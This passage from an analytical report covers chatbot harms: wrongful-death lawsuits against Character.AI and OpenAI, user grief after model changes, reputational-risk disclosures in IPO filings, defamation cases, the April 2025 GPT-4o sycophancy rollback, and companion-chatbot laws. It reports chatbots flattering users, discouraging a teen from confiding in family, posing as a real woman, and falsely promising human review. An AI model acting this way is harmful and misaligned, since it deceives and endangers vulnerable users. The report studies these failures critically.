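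Character Technologies offered condolences and pointed to its safety measures, including a notice in the chats that characters aren't real people. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Google said it had not designed or run the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to sue over the app's design as a defective product. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling didn't establish what had caused the death. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms and without a trial on the question of cause.

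### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court in August 2025.

The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened. They also accuse the company of rushing the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used.

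OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards. It added that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission.

Both accounts of the chats could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It is harder to settle whether their son would have lived if the replies had been better, and no court had ruled on that when OpenAI filed its answer.

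Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. That week, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of separate harms. The eight states' complaints are not independent findings, because the states coordinated them, used the same outside lawyers and shared long identical passages.

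### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, even without a comparison group. Brooks's transcripts show that ChatGPT promised a user a human review, and OpenAI confirmed that the promise was false. A case can also show how a failure develops, which helps people who design tests. The Raines, for example, describe use that shifted over several months from homework to confiding in the chatbot.

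Individual cases are weak evidence that a chatbot caused a death, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the global rate, there would be about 80,000 such deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Dozens of lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate.

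Lawsuits leave out good outcomes and can also miss harms. A person whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue, and a family that never finds the transcripts may not learn that a chatbot was involved.

A verdict wouldn't fully settle the matter either. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and they can find a product legally responsible for a death that also had other causes. That is sensible for deciding compensation, but to estimate how many deaths better safeguards would prevent, researchers would still need data on many people, including those who weren't harmed.

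### When a companion changes or closes

Some of the clearest reports of attachment come from people whose chatbot has changed or disappeared. When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks asked its users how they felt. Their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

Boles reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied two such changes on a larger scale. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's earlier models with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The researchers compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone"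 or had become "someone else".

Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". De Freitas notes that such words are not a clinical assessment. An update can also change who posts. Someone who has used Replika happily for two years may post for the first time when an update makes it reject him, which would raise the share of negative posts even if most users didn't mind the update.

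OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of the August change, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite protests and petitions. By the company's count, about 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it on a given day. This figure doesn't measure attachment, because some people preferred GPT-4o for their writing and people who didn't pay couldn't choose it.

Grief of this kind is good evidence of attachment, but not by itself evidence that the attachment was harmful. People also grieve for dogs that were good for them. De Freitas similarly says that attachment to an AI can give people security and make them more resilient, but also leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. A sad post about an update rarely contains enough information to judge whether the attachment had become emotional overreliance.

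The distress can still be a harm, but the change causes it, so a company could address it without discouraging attachment. It could give notice, keep the old version available for a while or let users take their chat history elsewhere. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and negative posts rose by 13 points, compared with 25 after Replika's sudden change. The smaller rise might suggest that notice helps, but Replika's users were probably more attached to begin with.

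Companies also can't avoid the problem by never changing their chatbots. Boles links Replika's update to the Italian data protection authority's concerns about children, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to users' anger about unwanted sexual advances. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor. In both cases, a change that protected some users hurt others, and the most upset users may have been among those with the most to gain from it in the long run.

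To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months after a change and ask whether the grief had passed and what had replaced the chatbot. If the meditation app closed, Nora might be miserable for several weeks and then start calling her friends again.

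## Reputational harm as a risk category

Companies have a strong reason to act on harms that embarrass them. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days when users protested in public, but Allan Brooks got only general advice when he wrote privately to its support team. Reputational harm, nearly always to the company itself, is therefore prominent in the documents companies write for managers and investors, although most expert classifications leave it out.

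### Where the category appears

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the general framework behind the generative AI profile, sorts harms by who or what is harmed: people, organizations or wider systems such as the natural environment. *Framing AI risks*, a summary of this scheme, lists damage to an organization's reputation along with security breaches, monetary loss and damage to its operations. The entries for people cover their civil liberties, rights and safety but not their reputation, so Elise would have to show that being called manipulative affected one of those three.

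NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions shouldn't affect the entry on reputation.

Some companies also write an impact assessment before they release a system. In Microsoft's 2022 template, teams list everyone the system affects and the possible benefits and harms for each. A team building Nora's assistant could use it to record harm to the app's owner, to users and to the people users talk about, but only if someone on the team thought to include the last group.

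Companies that sell shares to the American public must also disclose risks that could cost investors money. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Reputational risk was the most common kind, at 38 percent. These figures are for warnings, not incidents, and lawyers have good reason to warn broadly because investors can sue over a risk the company left out.

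Companies also choose which heading a risk goes under. Gizmodo points out that SpaceX discussed its reliance on natural gas as a regulatory matter, not as something that might anger the public. Another company could reasonably have called the same problem reputational.

Anthropic published its IPO filing on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" could result if models improve faster than the company can build safety measures. It also quotes a warning that a serious incident at a competitor could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry".

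A company can suffer reputational harm without its product hurting anyone. For example, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the courts rule (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A reputational risk score that combined this dispute with harm to users who are attached to a chatbot would be meaningless.

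Anthropic's IPO filing seems to contain little about misplaced trust. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, found one passing mention of overreliance and none of deskilling. Chakravorti was mainly concerned with workers who defer to AI, not with people who confide in it.

Companies that run companion apps have more reason to mention attachment. At least one has warned investors that people, particularly minors, might become unduly dependent on its products, and that this could lead to lawsuits, removal from app stores and reputational harm. In a warning to investors, the harm is the company's loss, and users' dependence is listed as a cause of it.

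SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, after acquiring xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. It designed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes to be less reserved, according to a company description quoted by PC Gamer. SpaceX said that "Spicy" mode brought "heightened risks, including reputational harm", according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The company used the same language about its rockets in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, where it warned that an accident involving "any human fatalities" could cause it substantial losses, including reputational harm. Companies use this callous-sounding language because the law requires them to tell investors about threats to their money.

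### Bing, Air Canada and Meta

Of the best-known chatbot embarrassments, only Bing's clearly depended on a long conversation. The chatbot declared its love to *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose during an exchange of about two hours. Microsoft had already noticed that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or take on a tone the company hadn't intended.

On February 17, 2023, the day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it kept loosening them over the following months.

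The limit protected Microsoft's reputation and probably spared some users a disturbing conversation. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping after his. But the limit would have done little about a nightly habit, because someone like Nora could still have had ten five-turn conversations every evening.

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to Jake Moffatt, who had asked about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

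Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

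Moffatt's case is only partly one of capability misunderstanding. His false belief was about a fare rule, but he had also assumed that a chatbot on an airline's website could state the airline's rules correctly, and the tribunal thought that assumption was reasonable. Much of the worldwide publicity concerned Air Canada's legal argument, which suggests that the airline could have avoided most of the damage to its reputation by paying the refund.

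In August 2025, Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal standards for Meta's chatbots, which said it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them. The document would have damaged Meta's reputation even if no child had ever had such a conversation.

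On the same day, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and had given him an address. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and died of his injuries. His belief that she was real was the most basic form of capability misunderstanding. Without press coverage, Meta would have suffered almost no reputational damage, even though his family's loss would have been the same.

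### Users whose chats become public

Users can harm their reputations by pressing a button by mistake, as happened on Meta's AI app. ChatGPT and Grok had similar problems in the summer of 2025. People who created a link to share a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it. *Fast Company* reported in July that Google was showing nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some very personal. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and began working with search engines to take the pages down.

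In August, *Forbes* found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When users pressed "share", the app created a web page that search engines could read. Users hadn't opted in to this, and the app didn't warn them about it.

These exposures also involve capability misunderstanding, since the users were wrong about what a button did. A clear warning would have prevented much of the harm. Taking the pages down afterward was less effective, because one researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of the ChatGPT conversations.

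Reputational harm doesn't require long use, but a long conversation can make it worse. A shared link usually exposes one whole conversation. Someone who has confided in the same chat for two months may therefore reveal all of it by mistake, while someone who starts a new chat every night would reveal only one evening.

The number of exposed conversations is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Most of the pages didn't show the user's name, and many contained nothing embarrassing. Others included enough detail about a job, a town or a marriage for a colleague to recognize the writer. Finding out how often anyone was recognized would require a survey of the people affected.

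### Third parties and defamation

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact, made to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. The first American defamation ruling on a chatbot came in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host from Georgia. In May 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

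In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI. It found that the journalist hadn't believed the claim and that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

The argument about a reasonable reader may weaken as chatbots become more accurate and users have better reason to believe them, even if a standing notice warns about errors.

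Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist with a large online following, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement doesn't show that he would have won in court, and his ability to embarrass Meta may have helped him as much as the strength of his claim.

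The largest claimed loss comes from AI search summaries rather than a chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because its summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts as a result, and it is seeking more than $100 million.

In Europe, people can also challenge false chatbot statements under data protection law. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and it included correct details about his family and home town. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him in March 2025. Because noyb argued that the law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, he didn't have to show that anyone had believed the false answer.

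In each of these disputes, a single question was enough to cause the harm. The harm to third parties that grows with long use is different and rarely reaches a court. Nora's assistant called Elise manipulative, which American courts would probably treat as opinion, and therefore generally not defamatory. By then, weeks of one-sided replies might already have lowered Elise's standing with the person whose opinion mattered most to her. People a chatbot disparages in this way usually don't know it, so they can't complain.

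### What bad publicity costs a company

On February 8, 2023, after an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot was found to contain a factual error about a space telescope, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7 percent, losing about $100 billion in market value. Google had also held a disappointing presentation that day, and investors were worried about competition from Bing, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the error. The share price recovered within months.

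Usage figures show hardly any damage from bad publicity. Bing passed 100 million daily users in March 2023, about three weeks after the Roose article, and ChatGPT kept gaining users while lawsuits against OpenAI accumulated. Both products might have grown faster without the bad publicity.

Character.AI is a more relevant test because emotional attachment is central to its product. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, the company still had about 20 million monthly users, and its chief executive expected annualized revenue of about $50 million by the end of the year. The next month it stopped offering open-ended chats to minors, who it said made up less than 10 percent of its users. The visible damage to the company was the lawsuit, which it settled, and the loss of some young users, though it might also have attracted more investors or partners without the case.

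Companies can measure legal costs more easily than lost trust. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an incident report with an AI-written summary. The report links the money to sexualized images Grok made of real people, including minors, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of harmful conversations. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters add that regulators might bar xAI, or possibly all of SpaceX, from some markets.

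Harm to chatbot users can also damage a company's reputation. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that in June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety while it was preparing to sell shares.

Insurance might eventually provide better numbers. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from chatbot errors, including the cost of claims like Moffatt's. Premiums and payouts could show how often such errors lead to claims, though not how much they damage trust. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but this does not help investors estimate the cost of emotional dependence.

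The evidence on how reputational harm affects deployers is mostly anecdotal. It consists of single events without a comparison group, at companies growing so fast that even a substantial loss of trust might not show in their totals. A company could learn more by asking users whether they had heard of an incident and comparing later product use between those who had and those who hadn't, although people who follow the news closely differ from other users in many ways.

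### Whether the category helps users

The argument for listing reputational harm is that it helps companies notice problems early. It can take years to show that a chatbot makes people lonelier, but a newspaper can put a bad transcript on its front page the next day. Managers understand that risk without training in psychology, and legal and communications departments already have budgets for it.

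Critics reply that a company worried about its reputation will work on the most visible problems, which may not be the ones that hurt users most. It can also reduce its reputational risk by hiding a problem instead of solving it.

The Bing case supports the first argument. Microsoft acted within a day of the article, without waiting for evidence that anyone had suffered lasting harm. The limit it imposed served both its own interests and its users'. OpenAI's quick removal of the ChatGPT search option is similar. In both cases, the fault was easy to see and the company could fix it by changing one setting.

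Public exposure led Meta to remove the passages from its rules, so concern for its reputation did eventually work. But according to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and the prospect of a scandal hadn't stopped them. After such a leak, a company could lower the risk of another story by writing better rules, or by writing fewer of them down and restricting who can read them.

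Emotional dependence best illustrates the second argument. Nora's isolation would not hurt the app's owner as long as she kept quiet, and her nightly visits might even look like success in its usage figures. It became a reputational problem only when she published the transcript. Brooks's emails posed no reputational risk either while they stayed private. Prominent victims also have an advantage, because a company risks more reputational damage from harming Starbuck than from harming Elise.

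Some evidence suggests that companies see candor as a risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic made this and many other disclosures anyway, so the incentive to keep quiet isn't overwhelming. But Anthropic has built its business partly on talking about risk, and other companies may weigh the matter differently.

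Disclosure law limits what companies can conceal, but only where investors stand to lose money, and even then people disagree about what a company must include. A shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group sent its letter four days after the shares began trading, when SpaceX had already raised $75 billion, so the sale doesn't show that investors knew of the complaint and ignored it.

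The cases suggest that fear of bad publicity pushes companies to address faults that a reporter can show in a screenshot, but does little about harm that builds up unnoticed over months. This is a reason to keep reputational harm as a risk category, but not to use it to rank harms to users.

### Recording company harm and user harm separately

As a compromise, a company can record each incident in two columns, one for harm to itself and one for harm to users and third parties. The table does this for the cases above and for Nora's isolation before she published anything.

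| Incident | Harm to the company | Harm to users or third parties | Needed extended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's declaration of love | Embarrassing press | One reporter lost sleep; other users not measured | Yes, one long conversation |
| Air Canada's wrong answer | About C$812, legal costs and worldwide press | Moffatt overpaid until he won | No |
| Meta's leaked rules | Embarrassing press | Number of children affected unknown | No |
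| Grok's indexed chats | Embarrassing press | Over 370,000 conversations exposed; harm not measured | No, but long chats reveal more |
| ChatGPT's claim about Walters | Legal costs | None that the court recognized | No |
| Nora's isolation | None yet | Lost contact with her friends | Yes, two months of chats |

A single score for "reputational harm" would put Nora's case at the bottom. With one column for harm to the user and another for harm to the company, the company can see that a user is suffering even though nothing has happened to its business. The company should keep the two scores separate, because in a combined total a large enough press scandal would outweigh almost any harm to one person.

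Separate columns also show when a remedy helps one side but harms the other. Making Nora's transcripts harder to export would protect the company, but she would find it harder to show a friend or therapist what the assistant had told her.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus, describing how its products could harm everyone else. He argues that shareholders should care about these harms because some may later cost them money. The Garcia and Raine lawsuits are examples of harm to a user that later became a cost to a company.

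Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of others. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort instead of results. A column for user harm could easily have the same fault if it reported that the company trained the model to encourage outside friendships, but not the share of heavy users who have lost touch with friends.

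Most companies don't have that second figure, so many cells in the user column would start out empty. These should be marked "not measured" rather than "none", or a company that never asks its users anything will appear to have the safest product. Publishing the column would also give opposing lawyers material to use against the company, as Anthropic's warning implies. A company might therefore fill it in more honestly for its own staff than for the public, unless regulators required its competitors to publish theirs too.

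## How the categories are revised

Companies revise their harm categories when an incident exposes a gap, when measurements show that a problem deserves its own test, when existing tests no longer suit newer models, and when a law introduces its own definition. All four happened between April 2025 and September 2026. Several of the changes made later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

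OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt"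 slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published guidelines for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before a launch measured sycophancy. The company's research on emotional reliance wasn't part of the launch process either.

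OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to that process. It also promised to treat behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its testers' judgment was the only evidence. The second promise matters more because it covers problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would probably help against flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about dependence, since someone who relies on a chatbot more every month may be satisfied the whole time.

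### Two additions in October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The company estimated that heightened attachment was about as common as explicit signs of suicidal planning, so testing for only one of the two would have been hard to justify.

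Measurement was probably only one of the reasons. The GPT-4o episode had shown the consequences of leaving research out of the launch process, and the Raine family had sued OpenAI in August. Still, nearly six months passed between OpenAI's admission that the process did not cover emotional reliance and its announcement that it would.

OpenAI said it began its work on mental health emergencies with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The tests for mental health emergencies and for suicide could therefore both miss a severely depressed user who never mentions suicide.

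Once a test is part of the standard set, outsiders can expect a score for each new model and ask about any that are missing. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier versions on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when every recent model scores close to the maximum, so it no longer shows which one is better. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in outside material to take control of the model, because recent models had saturated them. The company had earlier introduced its harder Production Benchmarks, which include emotional reliance, for the same reason.

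Anthropic changed two of its tests in its September 2026 card. It retired CyberGym, a saturated test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and reported results on ExploitGym, where the model has to turn such flaws into working attacks. It also replaced its test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with a broader one with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each.

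The new influence test includes manipulation disguised as ordinary work, such as editing copy or sorting posts. Partial help now counts as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing the request. A model could therefore score lower than before without any change in its behavior.

None of these retired tests concerns dependence. Anthropic kept the two mental health headings (suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating) from its earlier card with CyberGym. The nearest equivalent for dependence is OpenAI's switch from fixed dialogues to simulated users after a model scored 0.976 on the older test.

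A saturated test can still reveal when a later version of a model gets worse. GPT-4o became more sycophantic from one version to the next, and a simple test that every earlier version had passed might have caught the change. A company can drop such a test from its main results and keep running it.

### The American laws

According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Congress had passed no chatbot law, although the House had passed one bill on children's online safety.

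Most of the state bills require regular notices that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users in crisis and reports by the operator. They also ban chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals and set stricter rules for minors. Several states modeled their proposals on California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance, and some video game characters and voice assistants. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT seems to fit this definition, because people use it for more than work. But JCOTS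 notes that some analysts think the exemptions could let mainstream companies escape the law.

Starting July 1, 2027, California will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

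These counts will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 5,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have twice as many users, or it may have made its detector more sensitive. The law says the report "shall include only the information listed", which doesn't include the number of users, so readers can't calculate a rate from the report alone. The report also won't cover dependence. If Nora used the app in California, her two months of evenings on the app would appear in the report only if it had referred her to a crisis service.

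New York's law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up conversations about personal matters, according to Mondaq's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect*. An app that does the other two but doesn't ask unprompted questions about emotions might not qualify. Under New York General Business Law's *Notifications*, operators must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. They must do this when an interaction begins, though they needn't do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The current text doesn't require the notice to say anything about the companion's feelings.

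Operators in New York must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. The law's five sections, as listed in the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, cover definitions, requirements, notifications, enforcement and severability, but none is about regular reports.

The definitions are still changing. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed another bill that would make operators of companion chatbots check users' ages, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that a business group considered the bill's definition of a chatbot too broad. The bill still needed the governor's approval at the time.

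JCOTS would broaden the definition further. It argues that separating "AI companions" from chatbots used for companionship makes little sense for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. The evidence on dependence mostly supports this. For example, people grieved for GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered as a general assistant.

One of the two Virginia bills that prompted the JCOTS study would have gone further than California's law. It would have required large operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risks to them. These operators would also have had to notify the attorney general within 15 days of any known death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to the chatbot. The legislature sent the bill for study instead of passing it.

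### China's rules on human-like services

China has rules that regulate emotional dependence directly. Five government agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide the public with continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

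The government added the word "continuing" after publishing a draft for comment in December 2025. The definition in that draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered emotional interaction of any duration. The final definition also excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The final rules would therefore not cover an office assistant that comforts someone once after a bad day, though the draft might have.

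Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. Under Article 10, replacing social contact must not be a goal of the service. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must use a pop-up or something equally noticeable to remind the user that the replies come from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind every user to watch the time.

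Providers must assess the safety of a service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when they launch it, add related features or make major technical changes. They must also do so when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it may threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, as well as how the provider handles complaints and users in crisis.

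The Chinese government forbids companies to induce dependence but doesn't explicitly ask them how many users are dependent. Dependence is not a separate item in the assessment, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that it may appear only indirectly, for instance in the figures on time spent.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction |
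| Notice that it is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always and again every three hours | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Always, and again if the user seems dependent |
| Dependence among adults | No rule | No rule | Providers must not induce it and must warn users who show signs of it |
| Regular reports | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and procedures | None | Safety assessments at launch, after major changes and at set sizes |

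Companies reacted to the Chinese definition by removing products. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the user-built AI characters in Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users respectively in March 2026. Tencent had closed the characters in Yuanbao on June 30. Just Security describes users mourning companions, including some modeled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The companies kept their general assistants running, although people can become attached to those too.

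The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably a bigger concern for the company.

### Categories that merge or move

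A category can also lose its own entry when a list is revised. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, included "overreliance" in its 2023 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. It used the term to mean trusting a model's output without checking it. In the 2025 list, OWASP replaced the entry with "misinformation" and discussed overreliance under that heading.

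The merger makes sense for security teams, since unchecked trust causes most of its harm when the output is wrong. But it focuses attention on what the model writes rather than what the user believes, so a team using the merged category would miss a false belief that Nora had picked up only from her assistant's tone. A company that sorted its incidents by OWASP's headings would also have seen its count of overreliance incidents fall to zero in the year it adopted the new list.

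In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for the most severe risks. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and a high enough score could stop a release. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec and its rules against using ChatGPT for political campaigning. The campaigning rules restrict people who use a chatbot to persuade others, but don't cover a chatbot that gradually changes its own user's views, which is the greater concern with long-term use. The Model Spec does cover that, but the GPT-4o update nine days after the framework changed showed that OpenAI doesn't necessarily test whether its models follow the principles in the Model Spec.

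The MIT repository is a good model for adding categories. Slattery and colleagues release numbered versions as they add new frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, listed 777 risks from 43 documents, grouped into 23 subdomains. In 2025, the team added a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. They placed it at the end of its domain, so the existing numbers stayed the same and a company that filed a case under 5.1 in 2024 can still find it there. But the new subdomain will have too few entries unless somebody moves the older ones that now belong in it.

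### When a new definition looks like a new problem

Suppose a company reports in 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users are emotionally dependent. It counts only people who say that the chatbot has replaced their friends or caused them to neglect their obligations. In 2026, it also counts people who say that they couldn't cope without the chatbot, and reports 0.30 percent. Newspapers write that dependence has doubled, although the two figures are based on different definitions.

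To find out whether users' behavior has changed, the company can score a fixed sample of conversations from 2025 under both definitions. Suppose the sample covers a million users, of whom 1,500 meet the old definition and 3,000 meet the new one. The rate for 2025 was therefore already 0.30 percent under the new definition, and users' behavior hasn't changed.

| | Old definition | New definition |
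|---|---|---|
| 2025 conversations | 0.15% (published) | 0.30% (after re-scoring) |
| 2026 conversations | 0.15% (after re-scoring) | 0.30% (published) |

The published figures are in opposite corners of the table, so the difference between them mixes two changes. The company can separate them with simple subtraction:

published change = (2025 new − 2025 old) + (2026 new − 2025 new)

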